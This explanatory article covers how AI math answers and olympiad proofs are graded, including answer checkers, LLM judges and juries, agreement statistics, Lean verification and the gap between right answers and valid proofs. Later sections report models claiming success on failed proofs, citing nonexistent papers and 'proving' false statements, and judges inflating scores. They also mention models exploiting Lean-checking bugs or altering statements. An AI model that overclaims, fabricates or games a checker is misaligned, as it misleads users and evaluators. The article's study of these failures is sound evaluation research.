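- For an expression, it subtracts one from the other using SymPy, a free software library for algebra. If the official answer is (x + 1)² and the model wrote x² + 2x + 1, the difference simplifies to zero.

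SymPy would handle 1/√2 correctly, but He and colleagues found that their program could not match a√b with √(a²b), which are equal when a is not negative. The program is given only the two expressions, not the problem they came from. If a were −1 and b were 4, the first expression would be −2 and the second 2, so a cautious program should reject the match. A human marker would know from the problem that a was, say, a length and so cannot be negative.

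Tolerances cause errors too. The official answer to one physics question was 3970√2, or about 5614.43. GPT-4V rounded √2 to 1.414 and gave 5615.88, which the program rejected. He et al. considered the answer correct, although GPT-4V had also made a small multiplication error, since 1.414 × 3970 is 5613.58. A fixed tolerance, such as 1%, would have accepted this answer, but 1% of a large number can allow a serious mistake. The team therefore chose a tolerance by hand for each problem where the organisers gave none.

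In a contest with 30 problems, one correct answer that the checking program fails to recognise lowers a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. Balunovic and colleagues therefore added further checks to MathArena. When the program can't read an answer, it prompts the model to write it again in the right format. Dekoninck and colleagues introduced this step because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answer in a box, however detailed the instructions. A second language model, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, also judges whether the answer matches the official one. This judge and the program disagreed on fewer than 1% of answers, and a person decided those cases.

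The team also looks for suspiciously short responses, because a model that runs out of space before reaching an answer gets no marks. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on the 2026 AIME but did badly on the Apex Shortlist. It often reached its length limit there without giving an answer, which no answer checker could correct. Its score rose considerably when the team turned on a setting despite a software warning that it was out of date.

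### Letting a language model decide

In August 2026, MathArena replaced its SymPy program with an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether two answers are equivalent. As the problems got harder, their answers took more complicated forms, and the program needed more and more manual corrections. Language models had also become good enough to compare answers reliably. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the judge on earlier responses whose correct marks they knew, and its marks matched 99.65% of the time. The test used research questions, but olympiad answers are usually simpler, so the judge would probably do at least as well on them.

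Earlier judges were less dependable. Gao and colleagues found the answers to Omni-MATH too varied to check with fixed rules, so they showed GPT-4o the problem, the official answer and the model's solution, and asked whether the two answers agreed. Its verdicts matched those of human markers 98% of the time. They also used more than 17,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts to train Omni-Judge, a free model that others could run cheaply. It agreed with GPT-4o in 91% of cases but with humans in only 86%. A 14% error rate could easily hide the 8-point gap between o1-mini and o1-preview, the two best models on Omni-MATH in 2024.

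In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026), Ballon, Algaba and colleagues compared Omni-Judge with a newer judge, GPT-5 mini. Human experts examined cases where the two disagreed and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. This figure covers only disagreements, and the judges may have agreed on most answers. Still, some of the apparent failures on Omni-MATH were the judge's mistakes. Ballon and colleagues conclude that harder problems require more capable judges, or marking errors will hide real differences between models.

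### When the official answer is wrong

Even a perfect judge gives the wrong mark if the official answer is wrong. *CombiGraph-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad problems translated from Persian, lists several ways an error can get in. Translation can garble an equation or reverse the order of a list, since Persian runs from right to left, and an image can go missing. Some sources had a question mark in place of the correct option, and someone filled in a guess. Occasionally the organisers' own solution is mistaken, but reviewers may only conclude this if they can prove it or give a counterexample. They presume a vague or very short official solution is correct.

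Omni-MATH had similar flaws, despite its human checks. Ballon and colleagues went through all 4,428 items and found duplicates, missing official answers and empty problems. They repaired what they could, such as by restoring missing images, and labelled 247 items as unsuitable for ordinary answer checking because they require a proof, an estimate or a figure. The revised benchmark, Omni-MATH-2, keeps all 4,428 items, and the 4,181 unlabelled ones are also available as a separate set for marking exact answers. Neither judge performed well on the 247 labelled items, so the data still needs cleaning even with a better judge.

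Some problems are hard to mark even when the official answer is correct. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* leaves out Omni-MATH problems whose answer describes an infinite family of numbers, such as all those whose prime factors leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. A model can describe the same family in many ways, so including them would test the answer checker more than the model.

Wrong official answers matter more as models improve. If 1% of the official answers are wrong, they account for at most one in fifty of the apparent mistakes made by a model that scores 50%, but up to a third of those made by a model that scores 97%. A perfect model would score only 99%. In July 2026, *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) still described Omni-MATH-2 as far from saturated, but the papers it cited, from October 2024 and January 2026, are too old to show how the latest models would do.

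A benchmark's maintainers can find more of these errors if they publish the models' answers as well as the scores. MathArena publishes both, and AIMS's *MathArena* page at Stanford lists released responses for 1,734 items. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, a person should check the official solution. If the maintainers correct the official answer, they must also re-mark every earlier response to that problem, because scores from before and after the correction are not comparable.

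## How is a written proof graded?

Grading a proof means turning a judgement about a whole argument into a single number. Contest organisers have done this by hand for decades, and researchers who grade models' proofs have borrowed most of their methods.

### What the points mean

In practice, markers use the 7-point scale mainly to record whether a student solved the problem, rather than how much of it they solved. Evan Chen (2025) explains this tradition in *Guidance for problem captains*, which is for people writing marking schemes for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO). A student who has essentially solved the problem gets 5, 6 or 7, and one who hasn't gets 0, 1 or 2. A 7 is a complete proof, and a 6 is typically a proof with a slip that the student could easily repair. A 1 usually means that the student proved something useful but was still far from a solution. Markers rarely give a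 3 or 4, and do so mainly for two-part problems and for papers where it is hard to say whether the student solved the problem.

Under strict grading, a student's total is roughly seven times the number of problems solved. With more generous partial credit, a student who solved nothing could outscore one who solved a whole problem, which Chen considers unfair. The main argument for generosity is that very low scores discourage students. American contests are among the strictest about partial credit, and the IMO is more generous.

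The second-placed team's scores at the 2026 IMO, listed in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*, mostly fit the pattern. Of the 36 scores, 26 were 7s, five were 0 or 1, and the other five were 4s and 5s. All three 4s were on Problem 3, where contestants had to show both that the first player can guarantee a certain share of the stick and that the second player can stop the first from getting more. Perhaps one half of that argument was worth 4 points.

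### A marking scheme in use

The second problem of the 2021 USEMO is to find every whole number n ≥ 1 such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n positive divisors. For example, 2⁶ − 1 = 63 has six: 1, 3, 7, 9, 21 and 63. The solutions are n = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32. Final-answer grading would give full marks for that list, but the marking scheme gives it 0 points.

One official solution writes n as 2ᵏm, where m is odd, and factorises:

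2ⁿ − 1 = (2ᵐ − 1)(2ᵐ + 1)(2²ᵐ + 1)⋯

No two of the k + 1 factors share a prime, so the number of divisors of the product is the product of their numbers of divisors. Only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors. If none of the factors were a square, the total number of divisors would be a multiple of 2ᵏ⁺¹, but the total must equal n, which is not a multiple of 2ᵏ⁺¹. So at least one factor is a square.

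Writing down the factorisation earns nothing. Proving that one factor is a square earns 2 points, deducing that m must be 1 or 3 earns 3, and finishing the proof earns 7. Markers award the largest of these scores that applies, rather than adding them up.

A second official solution uses Zsigmondy's theorem, a result about the prime factors of numbers such as 2ⁿ − 1. It has its own list of milestones, and again a student gets no points for only stating what the theorem implies. A student who makes some progress on both routes gets the better of the two scores, not their sum, because partial progress on two routes doesn't complete either proof. Chen recommends a separate list for each type of approach.

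Similarly, only the largest deduction counts. A student who proves everything else but claims that all powers of 2 work loses one point. (The number 64 fails, because 2³² + 1 is not prime and 2⁶⁴ − 1 has 128 divisors.) A student who forgets to say that the numbers on the list do work also loses a point. A student who makes both mistakes still gets 6.

In other marking schemes, the points for separate parts don't simply add up. Markers describe some two-part problems as "2 + 2 = 7" because either half alone is worth 2 points but both together are worth 7. Similarly, an otherwise finished proof may lose a point for leaving out an easy step, but that step isn't necessarily worth a point on its own.

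Chen also advises against giving points for naming a theorem without applying it to the problem. The advice is about grading students, but it matters even more for language models, which can easily fill a failed proof with relevant terminology.

No marking scheme can anticipate every solution. Chen says it should cover the normal papers and leave the strange ones to the problem captain, the person in charge of marking that problem. One person then decides all the unusual cases, which helps keep the decisions consistent.

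### Coordination at the IMO

Consistent grading is harder at the IMO, where students write in their own languages and their own team leaders are often best able to read their scripts. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), the Jury approves the marking schemes before the exam. Afterwards, the team's leaders and the coordinators assess each script independently, then meet to agree on a score.

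Each problem has its own group of coordinators, who can compare a script with scripts from other countries. When a leader argues for an extra point, the coordinators therefore know what similar work has received. The leader and deputy leader of the country that proposed the problem mark the host country's scripts, so the host's students can't benefit from friendly coordinators.

A quick reading by an expert is much weaker evidence than a coordinated score. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a marker describes how AI company representatives carried laptops around the 2025 IMO closing party and asked coordinators to evaluate their models' solutions on the spot.

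### Experts grading models

Researchers have copied parts of this process. For the 2025 USAMO, *Proof or Bluff?* used four graders who had been on national IMO teams or had reached the final stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year to settle ambiguities, then graded anonymised solutions. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were added later, so the graders could partly tell which solutions came from those two models.

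Dekoninck and colleagues had two experts grade the models' solutions to the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a university contest. Each expert graded five of the ten problems and reviewed the other's decisions. The researchers also persuaded the organisers of two other university contests that year to mark the models' work. The Putnam graders knew that AI systems had written the solutions, but not which system had written each one. At Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer competition, where human contestants also submit PDFs, the official graders did not know that AI had written any of the solutions, so their marks are the best protected against bias for or against AI.

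Grading written proofs takes a lot of expert time. In 2026, the organisers of First Proof, a test with research problems, paid experts to meet at Harvard for two days of grading. One organiser, Lauren Williams, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

### A jury of language models

For the 2026 USAMO, Dekoninck and colleagues had language models do most of the first reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro first read several reference solutions to each problem and drafted a marking scheme with milestones, deductions and alternative routes. Several drafts were poor, and some were so rigid that they ruled out small variations on a valid approach, so the team rewrote much of the text. They still underestimated how much the wording mattered. Small flaws in phrasing often misled the model judges and caused many of their disagreements with human graders.

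Next, Gemini rewrote every proof in the same format. It removed redundant text, such as a restatement of the problem, and put the argument into formal mathematical language. This should make it harder for a judge to favour a familiar style. Gemini might also fix a gap in a proof while rewriting it, so the team checked by hand that it was following its instructions.

Three LLM judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each proof. They could run code to check algebra and calculations. If their scores were within one point, the proof got the lowest of the three, because the team had found that LLM judges tend to be too generous. If the scores were further apart, such as 2, 7 and 7, each judge would see all three evaluations and try to resolve the disagreement, and the proof would get the lowest revised score. Because of a bug, the program also skipped this second round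 when the gap was two points. Dekoninck and colleagues recommend a one-point limit for future use.

Finally, people reviewed every solution with the judges' explanations available. The two geometry problems were hard to review because many models had solved them with pages of algebra. For these problems, the reviewers assumed the judges had together found every error, and focused on penalising the same error equally across solutions.

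The table shows the scores for proofs by the three models that also served as judges.

| Author of the proofs | Human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

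The jury's totals are very close to the human reviewers' totals. GPT-5.4 would have done just as well alone, but the team could not have known that in advance. With Gemini as the only judge, Opus's score would have been 19 points too high. The agreement probably makes the jury look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the human reviewers had read its explanations and relied on it to find the errors in geometry.

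### Generous, or biased towards itself?

Opus gave its own proofs 58.9%, while human graders gave them 47.0%. Gemini, which had not written the proofs, scored them even higher. The high scores may therefore reflect leniency in both models rather than self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own work.

The percentages are consistent with four attempts at each of the six problems, for a maximum of 168 points per model. On that basis, Gemini gave its own proofs 19 points too many and Opus's proofs 32 too many. Opus gave its own proofs 20 too many and Gemini's 10 too many. In total, the two judges gave their own proofs 39 extra points and each other's 42, whereas we would expect the first total to be higher if each judge favoured its own proofs.

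However, a lenient judge can only give back points that a proof has lost, and human graders had deducted 89 points from Opus's proofs but only 43 from Gemini's. As a judge, Gemini restored 44% of the points its own proofs had lost and 36% of those Opus's had lost, which could be a slight preference for its own work. Opus restored about 23% in both cases. Each model wrote 24 proofs on only six problems, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

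So the table is good evidence that two of the judges were lenient, but little evidence about self-preference. A better test would compare a judge's marks for its own proofs with its marks for other models' proofs that experts had scored the same. If the marks didn't differ, that could be because the rewriting step had hidden the style a judge would otherwise recognise as its own.

Leniency alone can distort a comparison between models, because it raises the scores of bad proofs most. GPT-5.4 led Opus by 48 percentage points in the human scores, but would have led by only 29 with Gemini as the judge. The order of these two models stayed the same, but a lenient judge might change the order of two models with closer scores.

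### Measuring agreement with experts

Proofs with known scores are a more direct test of how reliable LLM judges are. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built a set of them from the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They started from a correct solution, chose a target score at random and planted errors that should lower the score to that target, rather than collecting models' mistakes. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions, agreeing exactly on 58% of them and to within one point on 85%.

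Simple percentages like these treat a 6 marked as 7 and a 0 marked as 7 as equally wrong. The study's main measure, quadratic weighted kappa, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size and compares the total with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ)/(Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of proofs that got i points from the expert and j from the judge, and Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the judge's scores were shuffled at random among the proofs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling would give.

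Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 2, 7 and 7, and a judge gives them 0, 7, 7 and 7. They differ only on the second proof, by 5 points, so the average squared difference is 25/4 = 6.25. Pairing each of the expert's four scores with each of the judge's gives 16 combinations, with an average squared difference of 20.25. The 49s cancel, so κ = 1 − 6.25/20.25 ≈ 0.69. The table compares this judge with two others.

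| Judge's scores | Exact matches with 0, 2, 7, 7 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 7, 7, 7 | 3 of 4 | 0.69 |
| 1, 3, 6, 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.93 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2 of 4 | 0 |

The second judge never gives the right score, but it gets the highest kappa because it reliably separates good proofs from bad ones. The third judge gives the right score half the time without reading any of the proofs.

The two experts' grades agreed with a kappa of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, 14 of them in the main comparison with the experts. Even with an official solution and a marking scheme, the models' kappa stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education. Without those aids, the best model reached only 0.53, since the models had to work out the solution themselves. A few small models did better without the aids. When given the official solution, they couldn't follow it and made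 things up.

Asking a model to grade a proof 16 times and taking its most common score helped only a little. The researchers had set the models to vary their answers very little, so the 16 scores were probably too similar for a vote to correct much.

Their own method, MABGrader, makes the model consider every possible score. The model first writes a justification for each score from 0 to 7. Then, acting as a judge, it repeatedly picks one of the eight and rates from 1 to 5 how fair that score is. The procedure for choosing which score to examine comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. In round t, it picks the score g with the highest value of

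μ_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g),

where μ_g is the average rating of that score so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and N_g is the number of times the judge has examined it. The first term favours scores that have looked fair, and the second favours those it has seldom examined. The constant c sets the balance between them.

The main alternative was ProofGrader, whose developers had studied how agreement with experts depends on the model, the marking scheme, the reference solution and the use of several judges. The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote of 16 ProofGrader scores. The last two columns show how many points too high (+) or too low (−) each judge's scores were on average.

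| Judge model | Kappa, ProofGrader | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, ProofGrader | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |

Ospanov and colleagues report that MABGrader raises the four models' kappa by an average of 26.4%, though DeepSeek's model, which was already the best, gained nothing. MABGrader mostly corrects overly generous grading, and DeepSeek's model didn't have that problem. MABGrader also needs an official solution and a marking scheme, so it can't yet grade a proof of a new result.

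The same study tested the instructions from ProofAutoGrader, the automatic grader in Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench. Luong and colleagues developed it alongside IMO-GradingBench, a set of proofs for testing graders. With the same four models and voting method, its instructions produced a lower kappa than ProofGrader's for every model, though the difference was at most 0.03 for three of them.

These results look much worse than those of the USAMO 2026 jury, whose scores matched the human ones for almost all solutions, but the tasks were different. The jury included GPT-5.4, an excellent judge, and many of the proofs it graded were nearly perfect. The planted errors were subtle and designed to produce every score on the scale, including the middle scores that graders normally avoid. The experts who graded these solutions also weren't influenced by a jury's explanations. However, 48 solutions to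 six problems are a small sample, and a judge that misses planted errors might still catch the mistakes that models make on their own.

### Letting a computer check the proof

Lean avoids the need for a judge. Someone states the theorem in Lean's formal language, and the model writes a proof in the same language. A program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, the assumptions or theorems that Lean has already checked. The 1959 IMO problem about the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) takes one line to state:

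`theorem imo1959 (n : ℕ) : Nat.gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1`

In words, for every natural number n, the greatest common divisor of the numerator and denominator is 1. If Lean accepts a proof of that line, the proof has no gaps.

Lean only guarantees that the proof proves the formal statement, which may not match the exam problem. For instance, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from the exam can change its meaning. If the formal assumptions accidentally contradict each other, a model can prove anything from them.

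Problems in which the solver must find something cause another difficulty. Suppose the formal version of the USEMO problem requires a set S and a proof that S contains exactly those n for which 2ⁿ − 1 has n divisors. A model could define S as "the numbers n for which 2ⁿ − 1 has n divisors". The proof is then trivial, and Lean accepts it. The person writing the formal statement can prevent this by including the answer, but that makes the problem easier. Alternatively, someone can check afterwards that the model's answer is explicit.

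People who translate problems into Lean need some agreement even on harmless choices. If a problem says "call a number surprising if...", the definition can go into Lean as a definition or as an assumption of the theorem. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* (2025) prefers the assumption, to stay close to an older benchmark. Myers proposes a full set of rules in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, partly out of frustration that earlier projects had not published theirs.

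In a discussion with Rute on a Lean forum, Myers thought that formal proofs were easier to mark than written ones if the only scores were 0 and 7 and the formal statements were correct (Myers and Rute, 2025). But he warned that confirming that a file contains a valid proof of the right statement is harder than it sounds, and that AI systems can discover bugs in the checking process during training. Dekoninck and colleagues use a tool called Comparator to make sure that a model hasn't changed the meaning of the statement it was given.

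Axiom (2026) reports that AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom Math, solved all twelve problems of the December 2025 Putnam in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and the proof is 652 lines long. The third took 165 minutes, and its proof is 1,333 lines long. A person would normally write either proof on a page or two.

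No one has to read those lines to know that the proofs are valid. But according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), AxiomProver also translates the problem into Lean before a separate program checks the proof. A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. This is far less work than marking the proof, but it requires someone who can read Lean.

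Grading by Lean also tests whether a model can write Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best model on a September 2026 set of research theorems, Claude Opus 5.5, proved only 47.2% of them, although a reviewer had kept only theorems whose proofs looked feasible in Lean. GPT-6.1 Sol led on all of the group's other current benchmarks but scored 35.8% on this one, perhaps because Opus is better at programming. Some recent systems built to prove theorems in Lean cost more than $50 per problem. A model that has found the right proof but can't formalise one routine step gets no credit, while an IMO marker might have given the same proof 6 points out of 7.

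### Correct proofs that are hard to read

Olympiad markers give no points for style, so a clumsy but complete proof still gets the full 7 points. Clarity affects the score only when a marker can't work out what the solver meant. But two proofs that both earn 7 points can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from or check.

The human graders of the 2026 USAMO consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow. These proofs were precise and well organised, with separate claims and lemmas (smaller results proved along the way) where these helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to explain each intermediate step. Qwen3.5-397B often left out important details, while GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to follow. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are partly subjective.

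Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such differences on a larger scale in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. Their benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 competition problems with known final answers, but models must write out a full solution. An LLM judge first removes solutions with a wrong answer or an incomplete argument. They added this step because models that fail to solve a problem often write an elegant but incorrect proof, which would score well on simplicity. They then compare two models only on problems that both solved.

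ProofRank measures five properties:

- For conciseness, a strong model shortens the proof as far as it can without changing the logic. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words has a ratio of 3.5, and a lower ratio is more concise.
- For computational ease, an LLM judge decides which of two proofs relies less on long calculations and case checking.
- For cognitive simplicity, the same judge decides which argument is easier to follow.
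- For diversity, a model writes four solutions to the same problem, and another model groups the correct ones by technique. The score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of solutions in group i. It is 0 if all the solutions use the same idea and log 2 if they divide equally between two.
- For adaptivity, the model has to solve the problem with a particular technique taken from human solutions.

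DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proofs were the most concise and used the least calculation, and GPT-5.6 Sol was best at using the technique it was given. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. Most of the measures were only weakly related to how many problems a model solved, so you can't tell much about how readable a model's proofs are from its accuracy.

Of these measures, only adaptivity is clearly better when it is higher. An expert may like a proof that omits every routine step, including steps a student may need. The measures also depend heavily on how language models rate simplicity and repetition. Petrov and colleagues found that instructions could change how concise and simple a model's proofs were and how much they relied on calculation, but the model then often solved somewhat fewer problems.

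## Does a correct final answer show that a model can solve the problem?

In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above the level of the top 1% of human entrants on the AIME, which grades only final answers. *Proof or Bluff?* tested eleven reasoning models, including these three, on the six proof problems of that year's USAMO, starting within hours of their release. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experts independently marked each solution out of 7.

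The table compares five of the models. The AIME scores come from MathArena, as *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reproduces them.

| Model | AIME 2025, final answers | USAMO 2025, proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 19% |
| o3 | 89.2% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.2% | 4% |

Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Of the 168 solutions those seven wrote, only one earned full marks, Grok 3's attempt at Problem 1. The best total was 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the exam. The top four models got most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

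The USAMO is also a harder contest than the AIME, so having to write proofs doesn't explain the whole drop. A fairer comparison would mark the answer and the proof on the same problems. But the graders' notes show that many failed proofs had more wrong with them than a missing final step.

### How the proofs went wrong

The graders recorded the first serious error in each failed solution, which was most often flawed logic. Problem 2, for example, is about a polynomial P with distinct, nonzero roots. For a certain k, every polynomial of degree k with real coefficients that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. Contestants had to prove that P has a root that is not a real number.

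Claude 3.7 assumed that all the roots were real and tried to find a divisor without a zero coefficient, which would be a contradiction. It compared divisors that differ in one root and worked out what follows if the same coefficient is zero in both. It then drew a conclusion about all the coefficients from that one, but the argument doesn't cover the case where the zero is in a different place in each divisor.

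On the same problem, Google's Flash-Thinking model generalised from an example. It used a polynomial with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, found divisors with no zero coefficients, and treated this as proof for every polynomial. But the example is a special case. When all the roots are positive, the coefficients alternate in sign, as in (x − 1)(x − 2) = x² − 3x + 2, so none can be zero. Roots 1 and −1 give x² − 1, in which the coefficient of x is zero.

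Other proofs relied on an unjustified assumption. In Problem 4, a circle crosses the line BC at X and Y, and contestants had to show that C is the midpoint of XY. OpenAI's o3-mini assumed without saying so that C lies outside the circle, but the midpoint of XY must lie inside it.

The graders also noticed habits that probably came from training, since reinforcement learning in mathematics usually rewards a boxed final answer. The correct answer to Problem 5 is all positive even numbers. Alibaba's QwQ found this, then wrote that the problem required a boxed answer and boxed the number 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro once boxed an entire proof. Flash-Thinking ended an attempt at Problem 6, which requires only a proof, with "The final answer is Yes". *Proof or Bluff?* did not test the link to training by comparing models trained in different ways.

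Calculation errors were a smaller problem. The original DeepSeek-R1 rejected k = 4 in Problem 5 because it got 1,894,391 for a sum that had to be divisible by 8. The correct value, 3,395,016, is divisible by 8. Most of the other models handled algebra and arithmetic well, and all nine correct solutions to the geometry problem relied on long calculations rather than geometric insight. Models with the wrong strategy often repeated it in all four attempts.

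### Marking the answer and the proof on the same problems

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of proof writing from that of problem difficulty. Thirteen judges with olympiad experience marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct if they would have earned at least 5 points out of 7, and incorrect otherwise. For 112 problems from the AIME and three similar final-answer contests in 2025, the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer and had the judges check the reasoning.

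Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found about equally many right answers, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. So fewer than one in ten of Gemini's right answers came with a bad proof, compared with around three in ten of o3's.

o3 may have failed in some cases because it didn't write enough down. The instructions told models not to skip steps, and judges had to assume that a model couldn't derive anything it called trivial. This rule is reasonable for marking proofs, but it means the figures don't measure guessing alone. Bad proofs were more common on harder problems, and most common in geometry.

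*Brains vs. Bytes*, which used 455 problems from IMO shortlists, found a much larger gap. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), when o1's final answer was right, its whole solution was right only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and 0% for o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0.

These results fit together better than they seem to. Suppose that a model can prove a fraction p of the problems and guesses the answer correctly on a fraction g of the rest. The share of its right answers that come with a valid proof is then

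p/(p + (1 − p)g).

Suppose models guess the right answer to 30% of the problems they can't prove (g = 0.3). A model that can prove 5% of the problems then has a valid proof for only 15% of its right answers, while a model that can prove 80% has a valid proof for 93% of its right answers. A right answer is therefore weak evidence on problems the model can rarely solve, which are the ones evaluators most want to learn about.

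In one case from the corpus, Grok 3 mini had to prove that certain points always lie on a circle inside a triangle. It checked an equilateral triangle and a few numerical examples, found that the numbers didn't quite match, and attributed the differences to rounding errors. It then concluded, correctly but without proof, that the claim held for every acute triangle.

### A good construction and a wrong minimum

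Guessing is a particular risk when the answer is a smallest or largest possible value. In Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, the solver places rectangular tiles along the grid lines of a 2025 × 2025 grid of unit squares. The tiles can't overlap, and they must leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The solver has to find the smallest number of tiles needed.

One obvious approach is to leave a diagonal uncovered. Each side of the diagonal then needs 2024 tiles, one for each row with squares on that side, for a total of 4048. On an n × n grid, this method takes 2n − 2 tiles. That matches the true minimum for n = 1, 2 and 3, which is 0, 2 and 4, and so seems to confirm that the method is the best possible.

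A solver can even prove that the diagonal requires 4048 tiles. There are 4048 squares that share an edge with a diagonal square. Any rectangle that contains two of them also contains a square on the diagonal, so each must have its own tile. This argument is correct, but 4048 is still the wrong answer, because the uncovered squares don't have to be on a diagonal. On a 4 × 4 grid, the diagonal needs six tiles, but this arrangement needs only five:

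```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Each letter is a tile, and the dots are uncovered squares. The same pinwheel pattern works on the full grid, with 44² = 1936 square tiles of side 45 and 4 × 44 = 176 smaller tiles around the edges. The total is 2112 tiles, little more than half of 4048.

Finding this pattern takes ingenuity, but it only proves that the minimum is at most 2112. The solver still has to show that no other choice of uncovered squares allows fewer tiles, and there are far too many choices to check. One proof follows the uncovered squares from left to right. Let a be the size of the largest set of them that keeps rising, and b the size of the largest set that keeps falling. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres says that ab is at least 2025, so a + b is at least 90. The proof then finds

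2025 + a + b − 3

covered squares, no two of which can be in the same tile. Since a + b is at least 90, every arrangement needs at least 2112 tiles. For the diagonal, one of a and b is 2025 and the other is 1, which gives 4048 again.

Final-answer grading doesn't test this half of the solution. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI models that scored 35 out of 42 that year lost all seven points on this problem.

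Dekoninck and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in a question taken from a December 2025 research paper. It concerns networks of one-way links in which each point has at most four links. The task is to find the smallest fraction for which deleting at most that share of the points can break every loop in any such network. In 89.6% of attempts, models answered 2/5, based on a network with five points. The correct answer is 3/7, which comes from a network with seven. None of the attempts that gave 3/7 included a valid proof that this fraction is always enough. Several models cited "known results" that don't exist or are irrelevant.

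*ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, scores proofs and constructions separately. In 41.2% of the proofs that lost marks, the main fault was a missing central idea rather than poor presentation.

### Claiming to have proved something false

Students who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models in *Proof or Bluff?* almost always claimed success. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 conceded that it couldn't give a rigorous solution. In the larger corpus, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included an admission of failure, and o3 wrote all but five of those. The models had instructions to say when they were unsure of a step.

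Some of the false proofs included false references. All four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts at USAMO Problem 6 cited works that the graders couldn't find, including a paper with an emoji in its title. In more than 15 solutions in the corpus, Gemini cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist, often when the question wasn't about geometry. It tended to do this when it was stuck.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested this directly in *BrokenMath* by asking models to prove false statements. They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 contests and had GPT-5 mini write a plausible false version of each. An IMO medallist improved the wording and discarded the poor ones, leaving 501. One reverses the conclusion of USAMO Problem 2, so the model is asked to prove that P has only real roots.

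A response failed the test if it offered a proof of the false statement. The table shows how often this happened for five of the eleven models. The last two columns cover only the 318 proof problems, split by whether the model had solved the original, true version.

| Model | All false statements | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
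| Grok 4 | 43.0% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| o4-mini | 46.3% | 37.1% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

Most models were more likely to "prove" a false statement when they couldn't solve the original problem. But GPT-5 did so about one time in five even when it could prove the true version. Mathematical ability didn't prevent the error in every model either. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved about as many of the original problems as Gemini 2.5 Pro but "proved" false statements more often than any other model tested.

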